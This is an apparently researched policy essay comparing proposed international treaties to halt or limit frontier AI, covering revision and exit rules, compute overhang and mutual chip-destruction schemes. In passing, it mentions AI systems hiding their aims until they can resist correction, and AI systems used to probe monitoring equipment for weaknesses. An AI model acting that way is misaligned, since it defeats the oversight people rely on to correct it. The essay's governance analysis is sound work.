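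Governments and companies could also use the time to build defences. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants more work on secure software and hardware, protection against pandemics, and reliable supplies of food and other basics. He is unsure whether superintelligence is coming soon and favours these measures because they are worth having either way. Mowshowitz agrees they are useful but does not think they would be enough against superintelligence.

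Laws on who will command superintelligence have to be written before it arrives, even if some other work can wait. Some people would leave most of the work for later, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out and answers their argument. They reason that if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and nothing else will matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems, so they should concentrate on alignment now. This is reasonable for some problems, such as finding new drugs, where searching by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster. But people cannot leave the question of command to superintelligence, since someone will already be in command when it arrives.

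### Deliberation about ends

The most ambitious use of the time would be to decide what kind of future people want. In a 2020 book on existential risk, Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then begin a long reflection. For what might be centuries, people would debate what a good future would be before taking any irreversible step. Most people could carry on with ordinary life, and science and politics would continue. Ord considered the delay minor because humanity might have an immensely long future afterwards. MacAskill has defended a similar idea.

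The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in 2021, pointing out that irreversible change is common and does not need a dramatic decision. Many small choices about work, family, technology and belief can add up within decades to a different society, and that change would be extremely hard to reverse. To prevent this for centuries, some authority would have to watch the whole world and suppress much ordinary change. That authority might then become permanent, which is the kind of lock-in the reflection was meant to prevent.

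Ord's defenders can reply that he wants to postpone only a few drastic steps, such as handing control to superintelligence. Enforcing such a narrow rule would take much less power than enforcing a ban on all lasting change. But the rule would also protect less, because culture and institutions would keep drifting while philosophers deliberated. MacAskill has accepted part of Hanson's point. In 2022 he described a "lock-in paradox", in which society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of its values. Hanson's objection still applies to whoever guards those institutions.

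A second reply is that unrestrained competition might also end in permanent control, if one company or government reached superintelligence first and used it against the rest. It is hard to judge whether that is more likely than a permanent authority, and the answer depends mostly on how large an advantage the winner would have. Hanson's objection is strongest against a reflection lasting centuries and weaker against a delay of ten years, though ten years would also leave much less time to reflect.

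Plan A provides little of this kind of time. In the scenario, people hand control to AI systems in 2040, after a decade that transforms the economy. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, would prefer a slower handover, and Mowshowitz reports that the people who wrote the plan would too. Ten years allows for two or three national elections and a lot of public argument, but it is hardly long enough for the world to agree on how to live. The more realistic aim is therefore to prevent anyone from settling that question during the handover.

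### Pausing too early or too late

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what people could possibly have learned about making Mythos safe if they had paused AI in 2023. He thinks alignment has improved alongside capability, partly because customers want products they can control. Larsen replied that under Plan A, developers would scale up quickly to systems as capable as top human experts and pause only then, while the world was changing around them.

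The value of early research depends on how much of it still applies to later systems. If researchers spend five years on today's models and a fifth of what they learn carries over to superintelligence, they gain the equivalent of one useful year. If they instead spend two years on much more advanced systems and four-fifths carries over, they gain 1.6 useful years. Gan's policy of doing the safety research first looks good largely because Gan assumes in the model that old knowledge keeps protecting new systems. Gan finds that the policy needs research to be more productive if that knowledge loses value.

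A leading country that pauses early, over today's models, might also have no time left to pause over more dangerous ones. It can pause alone for perhaps a year before its rival overtakes it, and in the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) this limit hardly changes if the final period of rapid AI progress lasts 36 months instead of 18.

Waiting has its own dangers. A pause stops developers from training stronger models, but as Gan notes, the risk from models already in use continues throughout it. That risk could be considerable if those models are as capable as top experts. A later agreement would also be harder to verify as chips spread, and companies and governments would by then have more money and power at stake in continuing development.

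Buterin has suggested that people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it agree in advance on triggers for a slowdown, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. Sceptics could accept because they expect the triggers never to occur, and worried people because they expect that they will. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such a promise and why anyone would keep it, since AI developers have already rushed past many red lines that people once considered obvious. The triggers also depend on visible harm, so a system that hid its aims until it could resist correction would not set them off.

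Governments can start this work in stages. Inspectors and regulators need years of practice, which they can begin while AI development continues, and the public can start debating its aims at any time. Only safety research gains much from waiting for more advanced systems. This favours early work on verification and regulation, followed by a pause close to the dangerous stage, but it leaves the hardest decision, whether to pause, until stopping will mean giving up the most.

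## Who may revise, lift or end the restrictions

Anyone who designs a halt to AI development before the evidence is complete will get some of it wrong. The limits may be too tight, too loose or aimed at the wrong danger. Whether people can correct the mistake depends mostly on who can propose a change, who has to approve it, and what happens by default if they can't agree. Rival governments often fail to agree, so in practice the default often applies.

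### Six devices and their defaults

Agreements can provide for change in six main ways. Each puts the burden of proof on one side, which loses if the evidence is unclear.

| Device | How it works | Who has to persuade the others | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The agreement ends on a set day unless the parties renew it | Those who want to keep it | It ends |
| Scheduled review | The parties meet at fixed intervals to examine how it is working | Those who want a change | It continues as before |
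| Adjustable threshold | Officials can move a number without rewriting the treaty | Those who want to move it | The number stays the same |
| Staged lifting | Limits rise in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions | Those who want the next step | The current step stays in force |
| Amendment vote | The parties change the text itself | Those who want new text | The old text stays |
| Withdrawal | One party leaves after a period of notice | Usually nobody, though the party may have to give reasons | Every party remains bound |

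Suppose that five years into a halt, experts are evenly split on whether development can safely resume. Given the same evidence, the halt will probably end if the agreement has an expiry date, and will probably continue if the agreement has none and lifting the halt requires consensus.

A limit can also loosen while its wording stays the same. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of three each year and governments argued for 18 months about whether to tighten a limit on training, by the end it would permit systems that had originally needed about five times as much computation:

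3^1.5 ≈ 5.2

### The MIRI draft on change and exit

Article XV gives the MIRI agreement "unlimited duration". The restrictions continue until governments agree to lift them, so the burden of proof is on people who want to resume development.

Article III creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a technical body under a Director-General. The technical body can propose new limits on training runs, unmonitored chips and research, but either government can veto them. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can change these limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues kept the council small to make the agreement easier to adjust, though any lasting change still needs both governments to agree.

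Under Article IV, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each medium-sized training run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. If either inspector does nothing, the run cannot start.

Under Article XI, a government that faces a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the council can investigate, and if it finds a violation it can require more monitoring, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. But a surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, so either government could block one on its own territory. The other would have to rely on its intelligence agencies, whose independent checks the draft protects.

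Under Article XIV, the council can amend the treaty by consensus. Other countries can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council doesn't have to adopt their suggestions. A country outside the council might therefore have to follow new rules that it never accepted.

Under the MIRI draft treaty, a country could withdraw by declaring that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests and giving 12 months' notice. Cold War arms treaties contain similar wording, which leaves the judgement to the government that wants to leave. The MIRI draft goes much further than those treaties by requiring the country to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips during those 12 months. After it withdraws, other countries may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

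The articles on revision and duration contain no test for resuming development. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions in their explanation of the treaty. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts might have to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored development project. World leaders could add other requirements, such as a plan for mass unemployment.

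Leaving the details open is reasonable, because nobody yet knows what would be convincing evidence of safety. But a government that signed would not know what it had to achieve before the restrictions ended, and either council member could keep raising its demands.

An alternative version of the treaty spreads these powers more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, proposes a 15-country council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. If the council cannot reach consensus on a new threshold within 24 hours, a majority decides, so neither the United States nor China has a veto. A medium-sized training run can go ahead if the international agency has not responded within 30 days, though the agency can extend this deadline.

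Amending this version is much harder, because any member country can block a change. As an illustration, suppose that each country independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting a sensible amendment. Two countries would both accept it 98 percent of the time, but 190 countries would all accept it only about 15 percent of the time:

0.99^190 ≈ 0.15

The two-country council can correct a mistake more easily, but almost everyone else has no vote. The alternative gives every country a say, but risks making the text impossible to change.

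### Writing a test for resuming

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

A good test would measure the danger accurately even when people tried to cheat. AI companies would work hard to pass it, whether or not their systems were safe. Opponents of resuming might try to make it fail, for example by causing AI accidents if the test required a period without any. In one exercise Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system without making it produce harmful output on all ten tasks. When the public was invited to try, several people succeeded within five days. Governments that had relied on the first result would have let development resume too early.

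A council of experts could judge the risk as a whole, but governments might disagree with it about which dangers matter most or how cautious to be. Finke therefore recommends deciding the conditions for relaxing the restrictions later. The restrictions would start immediately and last five years, while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax them. The parties would then have to accept its conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

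This reverses the default in the MIRI draft. The deadline gives governments a reason to define safety, but a government that wants the halt to end can reject every proposed condition and wait for the deadline. Finke also warns that companies confident the halt will expire could spend its last months preparing to speed up.

Five years may also be too long to wait for a review. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause during which the number of chips keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumed development could catch up faster. Its rival would have 12 months to respond at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. In the main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating by month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to about month 32, which is still before the MIRI treaty's first review conference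 at month 36.

These dates depend on assumed costs and benefits, and the two main governments could revise the MIRI treaty between conferences. But the model gives a good reason to tie reviews to the growth in computing power as well as to the calendar.

### Bargaining under Plan A

Under Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's view, each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing, with no single global regulator. He compares the arrangement to the Second World War alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials coordinated constantly despite distrusting each other. Hundreds of American and Chinese officials would work out problems as they arose.

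Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities in stages, at the same time and by the same amount, then pause at about the level of the best human experts. If researchers had not solved alignment by then, the pause could continue indefinitely. Other countries would share the benefits but would not really have a vote.

In the scenario, American regulators want to ban continual learning in 2031, while Chinese regulators would allow it. Xi Jinping finally accepts a ban on condition that the United States adopts it too. Under the general rule, governments ban a practice once a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers it unsafe.

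Under Plan A, a method is allowed until the people who want to ban it win the argument. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a developer could not use continual learning in a medium-sized run until officials had added it to the approved list, and even research on it might be illegal. Plan A is therefore less likely to block a useful method by mistake, but more likely to allow a dangerous one while governments argue.

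The blogger 1a3orn objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A describes in detail how governments would observe and threaten each other but hardly explains how they would decide anything, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". An agreement is normally supposed to leave less room for threats. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes so that the stronger country does not simply get its way. Plan A has only two main parties and no obvious way to break a tie between them, and neither country would want to give a third one the deciding vote.

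An author from the AI Futures Project replied that case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation. The group had debated how much structure to impose, the author said, and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. 1a3orn answered that the lack of a procedure might stop governments from signing, since a president would be accepting a definite new vulnerability to a rival to avoid a much less certain danger. 1a3orn added that governments can detect a missile launch with radar, but would have to rely on experts who often disagree to recognise a dangerous AI method.

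Case-by-case bargaining would probably be better than an uncontrolled race. Governments that can see each other's research have more to bargain with than governments that have to guess about it. Informal bargaining also makes Plan A easy to revise, since there is little fixed text to amend. But whoever is strongest at the time has the power to revise it, so a government that expects to become weaker has good reason to want written rules.

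The most important change would come around 2040. Once people were very certain that AI systems were aligned, they would give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments continued to make ordinary policy. People could take that authority back only if the systems let them. Handing over the authority should therefore require much stronger evidence than raising the ceiling, but case-by-case bargaining does not guarantee this higher standard.

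### A convention at the start of an intelligence explosion

MacAskill has sketched a way to write the rules later, when people know more. Experts would define a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion, using measures such as AI test results and economic data. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month if an expert panel decided that AI had crossed the threshold. During that month, the United States would hold an international convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and did not try to steal AI models.

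The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development and on other problems that rapid progress might create, including new weapons, control of resources in space and the rights of digital minds. They could extend the pause if they needed more time. MacAskill thinks a declared threshold would give politicians a clear moment to act, which gradual acceleration might never provide. By the time the threshold was reached, they would have better evidence and could use more capable AI to help them deliberate. A month-long pause would also probably be too short for the United States to lose its lead.

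It would also leave very little time to settle so many questions. MacAskill expects people to do much of the drafting beforehand, as they often do for a new constitution. The United States would still make most of the final decisions, which he accepts because he doubts a more equal arrangement is politically feasible. One reader pointed out that the panel might declare an intelligence explosion too early, or that everyone might wait for one that never came while smaller dangers built up.

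The short pause in MacAskill's proposal puts the burden of proof on people who want to extend it. If the delegates deadlocked, development would resume just as it was becoming most dangerous. The proposal therefore carries little risk of a permanent halt, but it depends heavily on the delegates agreeing within a few weeks.

### A research pause that scientists lifted in stages

Biologists have already used a short pause to write safety rules. In July 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next.

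Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume under safeguards that matched the risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. As Scher and colleagues note, their guidelines still prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them from the late 1970s onwards, as tests and experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

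This is an encouraging precedent for lifting restrictions in stages. Scientists did not have to prove the whole field safe before resuming any of it, and the experiments they allowed first helped them judge the rest. But they could study small, contained risks, and those who had paused the work were keen to continue it. An AI agreement would have to hold between rival powers, and the most dangerous AI systems might be impossible to test safely on a small scale.

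The biologists also had no way to check for secret work. The Soviet Union was running a biological weapons programme at the time, in violation of a treaty it had signed. A voluntary pause among open researchers could work without Soviet cooperation, but an AI halt between rivals would require the rivals to cooperate.

### A 25-year treaty that became permanent

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, had an initial term of 25 years. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted it to last indefinitely, but some countries without nuclear weapons refused to renounce them permanently. As a compromise, a conference would decide by majority at the end of the initial term whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods.

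In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a formal vote. In return, countries without nuclear weapons got stronger reviews and new promises on disarmament. But they gave up the chance to make the next extension depend on whether the nuclear powers had kept those promises.

The expiry clause worked as intended, because the members had to reconsider the treaty and chose to make it permanent. That choice was reasonable, since the danger of nuclear weapons had not gone away, but it also made permanent an unequal arrangement in which five countries may keep weapons that the others have renounced. Scher and colleagues note that the members have never amended the text and rely on review conferences every five years to adapt the treaty.

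The same could happen with an AI agreement. Countries without advanced AI might accept temporary limits in exchange for a share of the benefits, and some years later the leading powers might want to make the limits permanent. Countries without advanced AI would keep more bargaining power under a series of short renewals than under a single long term.

A treaty's formal duration is a poor guide to how long it will last. The 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, began with a ten-year term. The two countries extended it once, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired in 2026 without a replacement.

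### Whether expiry dates really end laws

Sunset clauses, which give a law an expiry date, have a mixed record in domestic law. The American ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it after ten years. The 2001 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2010, but Congress extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent, since letting them expire would have raised many people's taxes.

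American states tried the idea on a larger scale. Colorado passed a law in 1976 that would close certain public agencies unless legislators renewed them, and more than thirty other states adopted similar laws within a few years. The reviews led to some useful reforms, but most of the agencies they closed were small. Several states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much work. Texas kept its system and has abolished dozens of agencies.

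These cases suggest that an expiry date reliably forces a decision but does not determine the result. Laws tend to survive when well-organised people benefit from them. At first, wealthy companies would want AI restrictions to end, but over time the inspectors, governments and firms that gained from the restrictions might start to defend them.

### Easy exit and hard exit

If one major power leaves an AI agreement, the others will probably have to resume development too. Letting each power withdraw on its own therefore comes close to letting the least cautious one end the restrictions for everyone. If lifting the restrictions requires consensus, any member government can keep them in force, whether out of caution or because it benefits from holding its rivals back.

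Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, because the fastest builders have needed about that long to complete a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, members could still leave in time to stay ahead. The 12 months in the MIRI draft would give other countries longer to respond to a withdrawal, but a government that urgently needed to leave might not wait. A government that sees no acceptable legal exit may also cheat, which is worse for everyone than an open departure.

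Treaty designers can reduce the conflict by using different rules for different changes. Officials might be allowed to tighten a limit quickly but temporarily, while the parties could loosen it together in small steps and reverse any that went badly. If the restrictions needed regular renewal, their supporters would have to defend them in public, and a longer notice period would discourage sudden withdrawal.

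Designers still have to decide whether it would be worse to end the restrictions too early or too late. Scher and colleagues think that resuming too soon could kill everyone, so they make exit very hard and accept that the halt may last too long. A government that considers the danger much smaller would want an easier way out, but its rivals could then rely less on its promise to stay.

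## What happens if an agreement breaks down

An AI agreement that collapses may leave the world in more danger than if nobody had signed it. The leading country may have used up its lead, voters may refuse a second pause, and developers may own far more chips than before. The chips are the most serious problem because they could make the next race much faster.

Negotiators can limit the damage from a collapse by reducing the capabilities each side would still have afterward. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into monitored storage. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Astral Codex Ten cites it as a warning that agreements can be short-lived, but Iran did not enrich uranium beyond its pre-deal level until 2021. Plan A, by contrast, would let the stock of chips grow enormously.

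### Why a later collapse could be faster

Plan A would hold back AI algorithms from about 2030, when companies are close to an intelligence explosion, but let them go on adding compute. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry wood to study it. If the fire gets in after all, it will spread much faster. His estimate of how much faster has three steps:

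1. In Plan A's scenario, the world's compute grows by 0.7 powers of ten a year from 2030 to the start of 2033. That makes 10^(0.7 × 3), or about 126 times as much, which Davidson rounds to 100.
2. Compute grows at the same rate for one more year and then by about 0.2 powers of ten a year until 2040. That adds a factor of 10^(0.7 + 6 × 0.2), or about 79, which he also rounds to 100.
3. Each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project.

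If C is the growth in compute since 2030, the explosion speeds up by a factor of:

k = 5^(log₁₀ C)

If the agreement collapses in 2033, C is 100 and k is 25. If it collapses in 2040, C is 10,000 and k is roughly 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The result depends heavily on the third step. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a lower figure in August 2026, telling Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, that ten times as much compute might make research about three times faster. Simulations with the group's own model suggest a higher figure, with a company that lost nine-tenths of its research compute slowing down about sixfold (likely range 3.5 to 8). The table applies each figure to an explosion that would have taken a year.

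| Effect of each tenfold increase in compute | Length after a collapse in 2033 | Length after a collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times faster | 6 weeks | 4.5 days |
| 5 times faster | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 6 times faster | 10 days | 7 hours |

All three rows assume that the same multiplier holds through four tenfold increases in a row, which is a lot to ask of it. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week to show its result, extra chips will not produce the result sooner. Suppose that such waiting makes up a share s of the original year, and that compute speeds up only the rest. The explosion then takes, in years:

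T = s + (1 − s)/k

If s is only one-tenth, a collapse in 2033 leads to an explosion lasting 50 days, and a collapse in 2040 leads to one lasting 37 days. The reader's objection therefore makes the figure for 2040 doubtful, but it gives little reason to worry less about the danger, because governments could do very little even in 50 days.

Unused algorithms would also pile up, since companies would publish even the methods that governments banned. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all of them at once. During the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would have enough compute for a fast intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to move first if it suspected another was about to.

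How much overhang matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without any agreement. Davidson points out that if an ordinary race is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a race that runs a hundred times faster can hardly be worse. But if the risk is only 10 percent because companies lack the compute for an intelligence explosion, a failed Plan A could supply that compute and create a danger that would not otherwise have existed. People with moderate fears about AI therefore have more reason to worry about overhang than people who expect the worst.

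### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

A Cold War pause in nuclear testing ended in a burst of the kind Davidson fears. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, with no treaty or inspections in place. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, although it did not resume testing. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

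On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than fifty nuclear tests that lasted about two months. One of them, on 30 October, released the energy of about 50 million tons of TNT and is still the largest man-made explosion. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks, and in 1962 the two countries carried out 175 tests, more than in any other year. The Soviet Union must have prepared its series while its diplomats were still negotiating. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

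The burst of testing largely made up for tests missed during the moratorium. The Soviet Union carried out 34 tests in 1958, none in 1959 or 1960, 59 in 1961 and 79 in 1962. It averaged 34.5 a year from 1959 to 1962, almost exactly the 1958 rate. But 1958 was a busy year, because both sides hurried to test before they stopped. The moratorium also did not limit the rest of the arms race, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961.

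This is one case, and AI differs from it because each improvement in AI may speed up the next, which is not true of bomb tests. The world also survived the burst of testing and learned from it. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions without sending inspectors. Governments might not get a second attempt after a failed AI agreement.

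### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's answer to overhang is to make sure that the new chips do not outlast the agreement. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if everything broke down, the world should return roughly to where it had been before the deal. The AI Futures Project calls the method mutually assured compute destruction. It has three main parts:

- *Location.* The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could easily defend its chips against the other.
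- *Permission.* American chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips need messages from the United States. Both governments also hold switches that can destroy the new data centres.
- *Reserve.* Each side keeps some compute in "cold storage", out of the other's reach. The reserves match what each had before the deal, about 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else.

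Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the choice of sites was "a very dumb non-technical mechanism", and he meant this as a point in its favour. Spies might disable a switch, but they could not move a data centre out of Mongolia. If war broke out, China would quickly seize the American sites and the United States would seize the Chinese ones. The owners would expect this and destroy their own chips first, so nobody would have to fire a missile. If the data centres were far from the rival, the two armies might fight over them, or one side might keep its chips.

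Plan A resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, developed with two co-authors in 2025. One of them complained that Plan A didn't mention it, and the AI Futures Project agreed to add a reference. Both plans rely on the threat of destruction, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction needs no agreement. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would attack the rival's project, by hacking if possible and perhaps by bombing its data centres. The threat is meant to discourage anyone from trying.

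Under Plan A, by contrast, the two governments choose in advance which chips they would lose and which they would keep. Kokotajlo thinks that if an agreement collapsed without such preparations, frightened governments might well fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, which could start a world war. He describes the mechanism as a fail-safe and thinks Plan A could work without it, but would be riskier.

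### Detecting a breach and acting on it

Davidson doubts that governments would detect a breach quickly enough. However good the inspections were, a delay of several days might be too long if an intelligence explosion lasted only a week or two. A cheating government could also copy its new models and methods to a safe place just before it lost its data centres. It might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment, so Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards against being used this way.

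He also doubts that a government could destroy the chips in time, because a country that was cheating could secretly disable the switches and fly in troops to defend the sites. By one estimate, an early attack that destroyed 90 percent of the leading company's compute and damaged the chip industry would delay superintelligence by about seven and a half years, but an attack just before the system finished training would delay it by only six months. Davidson would therefore forbid each country to keep forces anywhere near its own data centres.

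A third AI power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer stop a European project by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the data centres within China's reach, and could do little if China and Europe broke the agreement together.

Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy the chips would decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because the United States knows that Russia would strike back if attacked. The same reasoning undermines Plan A. If the United States cheated, China would have a reason not to destroy American data centres, because the United States would destroy China's in return.

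Davidson concludes that acting would destroy most of the physical economy. A country with chip factories and billions of robots could quickly replace its data centres, so its rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too. China might also end up weaker relative to the United States than before. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent, but with only the reserves left, China would have a tenth as much as the United States.

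Suppose a president considers losing the data centres, factories and robots one-tenth as bad as a global catastrophe. By a rough calculation, destroying them makes sense only if the president believes it would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points. A president who thought the danger exaggerated would refuse to destroy them, and a government that planned to cheat could wait for such a president to take office.

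Each nuclear power knows that the other could see its missiles coming. AI danger has no signal that clear, and 1a3orn told the AI Futures Project that this weakens the threat to destroy chips in response. 1a3orn expects leaders to think the other side is less likely to destroy their chips over AI risk and more likely to do it for some unrelated reason. For example, China might gain by destroying everyone's AI chips if its economy came to depend on them less than America's did.

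The AI Futures Project has answered some of these doubts better than others. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that nobody would destroy the chips lightly, since the retaliation would wreck the attacker's own economy. That reasonably answers the fear of casual misuse, but Davidson expects the prospect of that damage to make governments hesitate when they ought to act. The swapped sites help more with hesitation, because in a war the owners would destroy their own chips to keep them from the enemy, but they help less if a country cheats quietly in peacetime.

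Davidson suggests that governments could remove the hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres as soon as they detected a violation. Such systems would need the clear signal that 1a3orn says is missing. They would also leave no time to recognise a false alarm, a serious defect in a plan meant to keep mistakes correctable.

If nobody destroyed the chips, the race would resume, and Plan A would have brought China close to the United States in both compute and algorithms. Davidson fears that China could then win, and that the likely result would be a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

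### How likely failure is

Members of the AI Futures Project put the risk that their own plan would break down or seriously decay within ten years at about 50 percent, and the risk from a covert project at about 20 percent. The member who made the second estimate considers being overtaken by such a project about 1.3 times as bad as a breakdown, but sees breakdown as the larger risk overall because it is much more likely.

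If the two failures were independent, an agreement would avoid both with a probability of:

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

They are probably not independent, since the discovery of a covert project could itself end the deal. Failure also doesn't necessarily mean disaster. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent, and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

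An even chance of breakdown over ten years corresponds to a risk of about 6.7 percent a year, if the risk is constant. The chance that an agreement survives for t years is then:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/10)

An agreement would have a 25 percent chance of surviving 20 years and a 12.5 percent chance of surviving 30. Astral Codex Ten therefore recommends that governments achieve what they need from the deal within a decade or two. These odds also count against a halt of several decades, although a halt that stopped chip production would leave less overhang when it failed.

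Combined with Davidson's figures, the same formula suggests that Plan A would be more likely to fail in the later years, when failure would be most dangerous. Of the 50 percent chance of breakdown, about 19 percentage points fall in the first three years and about 31 in the next seven, when an explosion would be at least 25 times faster. These estimates are guesses, and a treaty might become more stable as governments got used to it. Even so, they leave little margin. In the earlier example, where a breakdown raised the risk of disaster from 20 to 30 percent, holding stopped being better than building at once when the chance of breakdown reached 50 percent.

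### Limiting chips or limiting algorithms first

Governments could avoid most of the overhang by reversing Plan A's priorities. They would ban new AI chips and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Davidson leans towards starting this way, though he is not sure it is safer overall.

Davidson's argument rests on option value. Nobody yet knows whether governments can detect a breach within hours, whether they would really destroy their own economies, or how well they can find covert projects. Governments will know more in a few years. If they limit chips first and later need more compute, they can build it, although this takes time. Adding chips first is harder to reverse, because if the safeguards do not work, governments have to demolish data centres and factories that companies, workers and customers by then depend on. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already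 lobbied successfully against controls on its exports, and the pressure to save most of the economy would be far greater.

The main argument for adding chips is that they allow safer systems. Developers with plenty of compute can use models whose reasoning people can read, which need more compute to run. Davidson calls this advantage "a big deal", but he replies that researchers will have to learn to align the less readable systems eventually, and could do so with the help of weaker, readable ones.

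Algorithms are also harder to contain than chips, because a covert project can steal them. Davidson would improve security and favour methods that work only on very large numbers of chips. Developers could design their software and hardware together, so that stolen programs ran badly on other machines. None of these measures would stop a discovery that made powerful AI cheap to train. One of Forethought's readers thought the approach worse than Plan A for that reason. The reader added that governments would have to argue about which research to allow, and that the result would depend on "which president shouts louder".

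A reader of *AI 2040* proposed that governments destroy many existing chips, the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them, because officials can count chips and factories but struggle to judge research. Rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive a failed agreement. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But the member added that while the negotiations dragged on, a covert project with 100,000 chips might be close to superintelligence after years of secret work on algorithms.

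Davidson's approach preserves more choices about chips, but it would delay many of Plan A's promised benefits. The rapid growth in that scenario comes from running enormous numbers of AI systems, which need enormous numbers of chips. Voters who had accepted a slowdown in return for cheap goods and a citizens' dividend might tire of one that offered much less, and without their support the agreement could break down sooner.

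## Enforcement powers and the risk that they become permanent

To keep an AI agreement in force, governments need power over chips, data centres and research, and they may not give up that power when the danger has passed. A later government could lift every limit on training but keep the registers, switches and inspectorates that enforced those limits.

### Who would hold each power

The MIRI agreement and Plan A need similar powers but give them to different people.

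| Power | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| License chips | An international technical body tracks new chips, and members sell none to outsiders | Each government registers factories, buyers and data centres, and must approve resales |
| Inspect data centres | International inspectors, alongside American and Chinese intelligence agencies | American and Chinese inspectors |
| Switch chips off | The council, on which the United States and China must agree | Either the United States or China |
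| Ban research | The technical body draws the line, and each government punishes offenders | Each government's regulators, after bargaining with the other side |
| Close a company's project | The company's own government, though the council can demand that it give up chips | The company's own government |
| Stop projects abroad | Any member country | Each power can destroy the other's new data centres |

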